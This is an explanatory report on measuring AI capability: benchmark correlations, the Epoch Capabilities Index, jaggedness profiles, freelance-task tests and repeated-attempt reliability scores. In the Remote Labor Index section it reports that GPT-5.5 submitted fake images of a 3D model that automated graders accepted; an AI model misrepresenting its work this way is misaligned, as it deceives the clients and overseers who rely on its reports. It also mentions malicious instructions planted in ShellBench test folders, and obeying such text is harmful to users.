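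Individual models can also differ from the common pattern. Suppose a general factor explains 75% of the variance in each of ten domains, and the remaining variance is independent across domains. A model's strongest and weakest domains, each measured against other models, would still be about 1.5 standard deviations apart on average.

Haznitrama and colleagues found both a general factor and large gaps. Besides the search game, they gave ten models a card-sorting test and a set of pattern puzzles. The models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which is consistent with a general factor. But on the search game with pictures only, the models' scores ranged from 0 to 1. Scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had almost no correlation with the standard benchmarks (0.09), although with ten models or fewer the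 true correlation could be as high as about 0.68.

### Why the scores rise together

Part of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to sixteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation is weak. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. One such benchmark covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, two models that almost any test would rank in the same order.

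Much of the agreement between tasks remains after accounting for a model's age or size. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of weights in each model.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world models can keep failing easy tasks for years if no developer works on the skill those tasks require.

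The Claude-like component is a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's success with agents did not bring equal success in mathematics. Epoch AI suggests a better test: measuring an unusual ability that developers have not trained for and seeing whether it improves along with the others. This is difficult for outsiders because they do not know what the models were trained on.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

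The general factor makes it possible to summarise a model in one number, and the best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles the two-parameter model, with whole benchmarks in the place of single items:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. The researchers estimate C at 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4o should score 29% and GPT-5 93%.

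A computer program estimates C, D and α together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The program can still put them all on one scale because the sets of benchmarks that different models took overlap. If one model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has taken the medium one and a hard one, the program can compare the two models by their scores on the medium benchmark, and then place the easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

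A simple average would not work with so many gaps, because a strong model tested only on hard benchmarks could have a lower average than a weak model tested only on easy ones. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares averaging with IRT in simulations and favours IRT when data are sparse. However, its simulated scores outside language tasks came from an IRT model, which gave IRT an advantage.

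The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses different anchors and, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A score 15% higher does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 23 °C is not 15% hotter than 20 °C.

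Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

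The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. An index of nine benchmarks like the exploit task and one like the counting task would rise steeply with the new version in the worked example. It would predict results well on the nine but badly on the counting benchmark. An index restricted to cyber tasks avoids some of this mixing, but it can't measure how well a model handles pictures or errands.

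Another weakness comes from using average scores instead of answers to individual questions. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the fitting procedure treats them as separate benchmarks and gives the same questions about twice the weight. Ho and colleagues accepted this because, for many benchmarks, only totals are available.

### Whether every point means the same amount

People use the Epoch index to say how fast AI is improving, which requires every point to represent the same amount of progress. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability, including the Epoch index, is an interval scale.

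The difficulty lies in the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. If three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve places them at equal steps of two units. Other S-shaped curves also rise from 0% to 100% but are not symmetrical. With one common alternative, the complementary log-log curve, the upper step is 57% as large as the lower one. With the mirror image of that curve, the upper step is about 15% larger than the lower one. All three curves put the models in the same order, so the order cannot show which step sizes are right.

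Using many benchmarks does not remove the problem. The fitting procedure can distinguish a jump in capability from a change in the benchmarks only because it assumes that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, which differ only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption. If the curves can take any rising shape, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects the overall picture less than changes in the benchmarks do. Test designers write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and many of those introduced since 2024 test reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. These benchmarks arrived at roughly the same time as reasoning models, which were especially good at them. An index that gives more and more weight to reasoning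 would show faster progress even if other skills had kept improving at the same rate.

This bears directly on Ho and colleagues' finding that the capability of the leading models, as measured by the index, grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Lewis admits that the evidence for the alternative explanation is far from conclusive. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases. The speed-up may well have been real, but the index alone cannot establish it.

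Even on a perfect interval scale of the ability to answer benchmark questions, equal steps would not be equal steps in usefulness or danger. An improvement in accuracy from 98% to 99.9% might be trivial for a chatbot that recommends films but decisive for software that steers a car.

### Estimates from few or similar AI models

Educational testers developed IRT for exams that thousands of people take. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the test-takers are often similar to one another. Krumdick and colleagues note that a leaderboard with thousands of models consisted mostly of adaptations of a few original models. Kearns used data from a later version of that leaderboard, so the 4,395 models in the table are probably equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

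In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well four common estimation methods recover known item properties and model abilities. They took realistic values from six popular benchmarks and used them to simulate answers under 18,000 sets of conditions. Some of the classical methods became impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the distribution of abilities was far from a bell curve.

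When models cluster at a few ability levels, an item's difficulty and discrimination are hard to estimate because parts of its curve are unobserved. If half of the models are very weak and half are very strong, an item that all the strong ones pass and all the weak ones fail could have any difficulty between the two groups' abilities. Its discrimination is also uncertain, since no model is close enough to the middle to reveal how steep the curve is.

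The Epoch index has a milder form of this problem. It estimates about 250 numbers from 1,324 scores, or roughly five scores per number. Its difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks because few models have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

Predictions of average scores are more robust than estimates for single items, because errors on individual items partly cancel out. This helps explain how Krumdick and colleagues could predict scores on new tasks from only 65 models. Showing that a particular easy question has a lapse rate of 2%, or a discrimination close to zero, takes far more data than showing that one model is generally stronger than another.

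The broad order of models also stays much the same when the benchmarks change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the Epoch index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks, and finds a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions. The wide range of release dates probably raised that correlation, so it is weaker evidence about the order of models released in the same month. When Ho and colleagues published their estimates, the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year. Their order could easily change with the choice of benchmarks.

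There is therefore good evidence for a large improvement from one generation of models to the next, but not for the size of a small lead or the exact date of an acceleration. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks avoid the interval problem. If a new model completes 86% of the exploits in a test and its predecessor completed 14% under the same conditions, it has improved at those tasks whichever curve a statistician uses. Epoch AI provides similar figures by converting each value of its index into a predicted score on every benchmark.

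## Uneven capability profiles: how they are measured and where they come from

A capability profile lists a model's level in each of several domains instead of giving one score. People's profiles are uneven too, but in a familiar pattern. Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's profile compared with that pattern.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

The term goes back to a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). They randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and a short course in writing instructions for it.

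About half of the consultants (385) developed a shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, such as listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
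|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last step about 25% sooner. On the brand question, they were right 19 percentage points less often on average. Yet graders who did not know the right answer found their recommendations better argued, even when they were wrong. Consultants who also took the course did worse than those with GPT-4 alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

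The experiment measured people working with AI, not the AI on its own. It also can't show how often consultants meet tasks like the brand question, because it included only one, which the designers had adjusted until GPT-4 struggled with it. But both projects resembled the consultants' ordinary work and were meant to be about equally complex. Many of the consultants evidently did not notice that GPT-4's answers to the brand question were misleading, though the same tool would have helped them with the other project.

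### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They first convert each of a model's scores into a z-score, the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores on the same task. Any z-score beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 or −3, is set to that limit, so that one enormous strength does not swamp everything else. The resulting list is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the list:

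J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N)

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

For example, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare two of the company's models on AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 6.24 points on the competition (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 percentage points).

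| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 points (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 points (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, so for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2. The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more on the task the older model was bad at. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method.

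Individual people would be uneven too. Suppose the same population took both tests, with scores that follow a bell curve and a correlation of 0.5 between the tests. The average person would have a J of about 0.4. About 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, but only about one in 400 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the real example, the mathematics average comes from participants in a selective competition, and the visual average comes from ordinary people. If the mathematics scores were also compared with those of adults in general, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

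The choice of tasks matters just as much. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took nine tests and scored 1.99 on eight and −1.02 on the ninth, its J would be 0.95, almost as low as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself would not have changed.

J can also fall because a test is too easy. Full marks in the mathematics competition give a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro's successors could score only slightly higher than it did, however much better at mathematics they became. A model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47. The limit on z-scores has a similar effect, because once a strength reaches the limit, further improvement in it doesn't change J.

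J also does not distinguish strengths from weaknesses. A model that matches people in three domains has a J of 1.30 whether it is three standard deviations above them or three below them in a fourth. If the fourth domain is attacking computer networks, only the model with the high score is a threat, and readers need the profile to tell which model that is.

### Unevenness on benchmarks and in use

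Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks measure from the jaggedness that users perceive. The two can differ because users may write unclear instructions, work through an awkward interface or ask for things that no benchmark covers. The product may also include tools, such as a calculator or web search, that make up for some of the model's weaknesses. A developer could therefore publish an accurate profile that doesn't match what most customers experience.

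They suggest measuring both profiles and treating a large difference as a warning. The difference could mean that users need help to get the performance the model is capable of, or that the benchmark's tasks are unlike theirs. These explanations call for different remedies, and testers could tell them apart by having experts use the model on a sample of the users' tasks. If the experts get good results, the users need help. If they don't, the benchmark doesn't represent the users' tasks well.

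### Rating the demands of each task

A profile can also be built without using a human average. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the demands of each question on 18 scales they wrote, covering abilities and knowledge such as logical reasoning, natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved behind their back might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

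GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated with their consensus at 0.86 on average. The researchers then estimated 15 models' levels on each scale separately. For natural science, they took the questions whose demand for scientific knowledge was at least as high as any other demand, plotted a model's success rate against that demand, and found the level at which the model succeeded half of the time. Llama-3.1-405B's level was 4.3.

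This resembles ability in item response theory, but the estimate uses only one model's answers, so it doesn't shift when other models join the comparison. It also depends less on the mix of questions. For example, Llama got 62% of the science questions right. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3.

Comparing a model's levels with a question's demands explains a failure simply. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its level on the second scale is below the demand. To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model, using the demand ratings and how hard each question was to guess. They scored each program by how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one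 the model got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5.

The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from a question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The demand ratings lost the most accuracy with reasoning models, and the strongest models often succeeded even on questions rated 5. The method would therefore need harder questions to work well for the models of late 2026.

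Failures on simple questions are a harder test for the method. The scales draw largely on research into human abilities, and the car-wash question would probably rate low on nearly all of them, so the method would predict success. One scale, atypicality, measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or online, and it might help predict failures on altered versions of familiar riddles. But if strong models kept failing questions that rate low on every scale, the 18 scales would be missing something that affects how machines perform.

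### Possible causes of unevenness

Karpathy's explanation is that models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A program can easily test code or compare a number with the right answer millions of times, but it can't judge business advice as reliably. In an earlier essay, summarised by The Decoder, Karpathy argued that what matters is whether someone can verify the result of a task, not whether they can specify the task.

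The profiles that Zhou and colleagues measured partly support this. Reasoning models stood out in logic and mathematics, while knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. But reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, where answers are usually harder to check. Only about 300 questions tested this, though. Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the extra writing. Training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing their profiles would be a better test.

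Checkable answers help a model learn a skill, but somebody also has to decide that the skill is worth training. A computer can easily check a count of the r's in a word or the loops in a picture, yet models have been notoriously bad at both tasks.

Some evidence points to commercial focus as a cause of uneven abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises the new models' strengths in coding, finance and the sciences, and the Claude-like pattern in Epoch AI's data also suggests specialisation. This is weak evidence about causes, because a company may advertise whatever its models turn out to do well. Programming is also both profitable and easy to check, so models' rapid progress in it could come from commercial focus or from automatic checking. If models improved as fast at work that is profitable but hard to check, such as consulting, that would suggest that money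 matters more than automatic checking.

The third proposed cause, thin training data, has the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from two simple settings, Bhatia's 15-puzzle model and the altered riddles. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different training data might make profiles smoother, and that training towards specific goals might make them more jagged. They propose testing both possibilities by measuring J at several stages of a model's development.

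### Learning where a model works

Uneven abilities would do less harm if users knew where a model was reliable. Gans has turned the bridge with uneven spans into a full economic model. Tasks lie along a line, with points scattered at random where the AI knows the answer. Between two points it has to interpolate, and its expected error is:

σ² = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

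The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. With λ points per unit of length, the average gap has length 1/λ. But a task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap containing a task averages 2/λ in length, and the expected error is 1/(3λ). If the same number of points were evenly spaced, the average error would be half as large.

A user gains 1 − σ²/q from handing a task to the AI, where σ² is the AI's error on that task and q is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using. A user who does the task without the AI gains nothing. Users who cannot tell where the gaps are must hand over either every task or none, and they should use the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Users who can see the error on each task hand over only those where it is below q.

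The table shows what Gans's formulas give when q is 0.25. A gain of 1 would mean a perfect answer every time.

| Known points per unit | Average gain without seeing the gaps | Average gain when seeing the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (does not use the AI) | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

With one point per unit, the AI is useless to someone who can't see the gaps, but someone who can see them should hand over about half of the tasks. Doubling the number of points makes the AI worth using for both people and halves the advantage of seeing the gaps, from 0.26 to 0.13. A doubter who refuses to use an uneven model may therefore be right to do so, even though a colleague who knows its weak spots benefits from it.

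Most users can't see the gaps in a model's abilities, so they have to learn from experience. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Users who give up after an early failure stop learning. The consultants' results are consistent with this, since a course on writing instructions did not teach them which tasks to do themselves.

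As on the bridge, scaling up the AI shortens long and short gaps in the same proportion, but only because Gans assumes that new knowledge lands at random. Developers can collect an AI's failures and train on them, which would fill the long gaps first. The model therefore shows how unevenness could persist as AI improves, but it doesn't show that it will.

### Whether profiles are becoming smoother

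*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a demanding test of AI agents' weak spots. Agents are given 240 real freelance projects, in fields from architecture and video animation to data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

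| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The test conditions changed along with the models. By July, the harness included a separate agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while its competitors had $50. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but its score would still be 14.6% if the other 22 were counted as failures. Anthropic itself reported the November figure of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better harnesses and larger budgets explain some of the rise since October 2025, but the improvement is still very large.

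A freelance project usually fails if any essential part of it fails, so a score can't rise this far unless important weaknesses shrink, but the score doesn't show which ones. Suppose every project has five parts that succeed independently. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could mean that the success rate on every part rose from 48% to 84%, in which case the profile was even all along. Or four parts could have stayed at 95% while the fifth rose from 3% to 51%, in which case the profile was very jagged at the start. The total could also hide large differences between fields, with agents completing most data projects but hardly any animations.

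新智元 also reports that projects that took people longer were not consistently harder for AI, so human and machine difficulty still differ. AI also had difficulty checking the work. Automated graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself.

Other evidence from November 2026 suggests that large gaps remain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. The tasks come from one organisation, and the standard for an employee is high, but the result shows that a model can have one of the best general scores and still not do acceptable work in a particular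 job.

Whether profiles are becoming smoother depends partly on whether "smoother" means that weak abilities are improving or that the distance between strong and weak ones is shrinking. Suppose a model's z-scores in two domains go from 1 and −1 to 3 and 0. Its weakest ability has risen to the human average, so it should fail fewer easy tasks. But J has risen from 1 to 1.5, because the model's strongest ability improved more. The Remote Labor Index is good evidence that weak abilities are improving, but not that the distance is shrinking. Measuring that distance would take a broad set of tasks with human baselines and no ceiling, repeated for each generation of models. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

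## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A capability profile usually consists of averages. If a model solves 90% of the tasks in a domain, the average does not show whether the model would solve the same tasks again, or how many of the remaining tasks it would solve on another try. This matters because some people need the right answer every time, while others need only one success in 30 attempts.

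### Scoring repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for testing AI agents in simulated customer service, where an agent has to follow the company's rules with every customer. Programmers were already using pass@k for code, where automatic tests show which attempt worked.

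If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent of one another, the formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts succeeds at least once in 30 attempts 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

| Success rate of one attempt | At least once in 30 | All of 4 | All of 30 |
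|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.01% | almost never |
| 50% | almost always | 6% | almost never |
| 90% | almost always | 66% | 4% |
| 97% | almost always | 89% | 40% |
| 99.9% | almost always | 99.6% | 97% |

Succeeding every time quickly gets harder as the number of attempts grows. Someone who acts on 1,000 answers a year and wants a 95% chance that all of them are right needs a model that is right 99.995% of the time.

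Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate both measures from every possible choice of k runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of those runs, and five of them leave out the failure. The model's pass^4, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed, is therefore one third. Its pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 100%, because every choice includes a success. Testers then average the results across tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for reporting only pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, often estimated from a single run.

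### Why one success is enough for an attacker

An attacker trying to break into a server usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, because a working exploit gives access to the machine. A program can check for that access, so nobody has to read through the failed attempts. If failures only use up computing time, the attacker can judge a model by pass@k, and a 10% success rate per attempt is enough.

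By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together gets one answer and often can't tell whether it is right. Asking 30 times would give them a mixture of right and wrong answers and no sure way to tell them apart. They need every answer they act on to be right, which is close to what pass^k measures.

The difference depends on whether results can be checked and how serious a failure is, so it does not always favour attackers. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can retry as freely as an attacker, while a fraudster whose AI agent has to keep up a convincing phone call can't take back a mistake. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose work a person reviews from agents that act alone. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably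 on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

Attacks also have many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the attempt. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each of which works 90% of the time, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. A single attempt then has a 12% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of 30 attempts works is 98%. An agent too unreliable to be trusted with a company's accounts could therefore still get into its network. The strongest models may not need the retries, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

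On a real network, failed attempts can alert the defenders. If defenders notice each failure with probability d and then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever getting in is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each try has a 10% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of being detected and ending the attack, the attacker gets in only 36% of the time, even with unlimited tries. If the chance of detection is 5%, they get in 69% of the time. Good monitoring can remove much of the advantage of retrying, but it doesn't help against an attacker who searches for flaws in a copy of the software on their own computer, where failures alert nobody. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can also move on to another after being detected.

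### When attempts are not independent

The formulas for repeated attempts also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average success rate of 10% over 100 tasks could mean that each task works one time in ten, or that ten tasks always work and 90 never do. Thirty tries per task would solve about 96 of the tasks in the first case and only ten in the second. Retrying is less useful to an attacker if the model keeps failing at the same tasks. The same consistency helps someone who relies on every answer, because a task that has worked once will keep working.

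*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for AI agents that attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about one task in 50,000. It was estimated to do so on 46.9% of tasks, so most of its successes came from tasks it almost always got right.

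Other models solved more of the tasks at least once but were less consistent. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, the highest share of any model, but its estimated chance of solving a task all 20 times was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of doing so, at 47.5%. A business that can automatically check results and discard failures might do best with Kimi-K3, while one that cannot would be better off with Claude Opus 5.

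### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's test of very easy questions, published on 24 November 2026, applies pass^k to the kinds of error that people share on social media. Kelly and colleagues sorted widely shared failures into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with false premises. Many of the questions in a trial set of 500 mixed several skills, so the researchers identified 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions that each targeted one, which would let them trace a failure to a specific skill.

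The 544 finished prompts cover 20 skills. They form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. In one prompt, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. In another, it has to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

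The main score is family pass^4. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts. The researchers ran each prompt six times.

The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Their scores on that measure ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index with Astra, scored only 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

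The corresponding score for succeeding at least once, family pass@4, barely separates the models. It was 100% for the top five and at least 98.5% for all twelve models that Kelly and colleagues compare most closely. Nearly every model can produce a right answer to questions this easy, but the models differ in how often they do.

People also made mistakes. Four human raters answered the questions independently, and Faisal gives their average accuracy on a single attempt as 90.8%, compared with Astra's 97.8%. The raters' average is inflated, because a seed question stayed in the test only if at least three of the four got it right. The raters may have misread questions or lost concentration, and they answered only once, so the test does not show whether people would be more consistent than the best models. Still, the results show that a model can make fewer mistakes than people on easy questions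 and look foolish anyway, because people find some of its mistakes so hard to understand.

### What the exam's failure rates leave out

The researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had failed in tests in May and June 2026, so the exam's failure rates do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. If the researchers had discarded nine questions for each one they kept, and Astra would have answered all the discarded ones correctly, its failure rate on the full set would have been 0.22% instead of 2.2%. The actual number of discarded questions could be higher or lower.

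A test based on what people ask for avoids this selection. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks modelled on more than ten million anonymised interactions with AI agents. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%.

That is far below the 96% to 98% of single attempts that the top five models got right on Humanity's First Exam, but the ShellBench tasks were harder. Agents had to do jobs such as reconciling expenses or replying to long email threads, using folders that were full of outdated records and sometimes contained malicious instructions planted as a trap. Many adults would find this work tedious and get some of it wrong. ShellBench is a better guide to whether to hand an agent a day's office work, and Humanity's First Exam to where a model's simple mistakes come from.

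### Random lapses or fixed weaknesses

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time, which under the same assumptions would give family scores between 52% and 72%, but all five scored above 80%.

The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. With an error rate of 2.2%, Astra averages 0.35 errors per family of 16 answers. All of them fall in the 7.6% of families that it doesn't complete, so those families average about 4.6 errors each. If errors were independent, the average in incomplete families would be only about 1.2. A single prompt that the model always got wrong would account for four errors, so the results look much more like specific weaknesses than random slips.

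Some randomness remains, as every top-five model succeeded at least once in every family. But a lapse rate that applied equally to every question could not be much above 0.5% for Astra, because lapses at that rate would alone make it fail at least one question in 7.6% of the families. Allowing for the small number of families, the limit is about 1%, which is below the 2% used in the earlier example of one easy failure and one hard success. With a lapse rate of 0.5%, the easy failure would favour the weaker model by 3.1 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1, but the two results together would still favour the stronger model by 2.4 to 1.

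Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, which also suggests fixed weaknesses. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Images appeared in 316 of the 544 prompts, so wrong answers were at least about twice as common on those prompts as on text-only ones.

Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because a model can use the extra time to correct a careless step in an argument, but if it has misread a picture, it will still be reasoning from the wrong information. If so, a larger token budget would do little to fix perception failures, even though it makes a large difference in cyber work.

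Agents working on longer tasks can have fixed weaknesses too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports results for 13 agents that attempted each analytical task three times. In the "divert" group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at any task, and the best agent did so on only 11% of the tasks. In the "stop" group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 was the same as its pass@3, which means it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none.

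If a model's errors are lapses, a user can reduce them by asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if the model has a fixed weakness and usually gets that question wrong, the majority will usually be wrong too, and the user will be more confident in the mistake. It is then better to check the answer another way, such as by counting the objects oneself.

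### Whether reliability keeps pace with capability

Humanity's First Exam tested all its models at about the same time, so it can't show how quickly reliability is improving. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and concluded that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested the models on two benchmarks, one with 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and the other with 26 simulated customer-service requests. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service requests but hardly at all on the assistant tasks.

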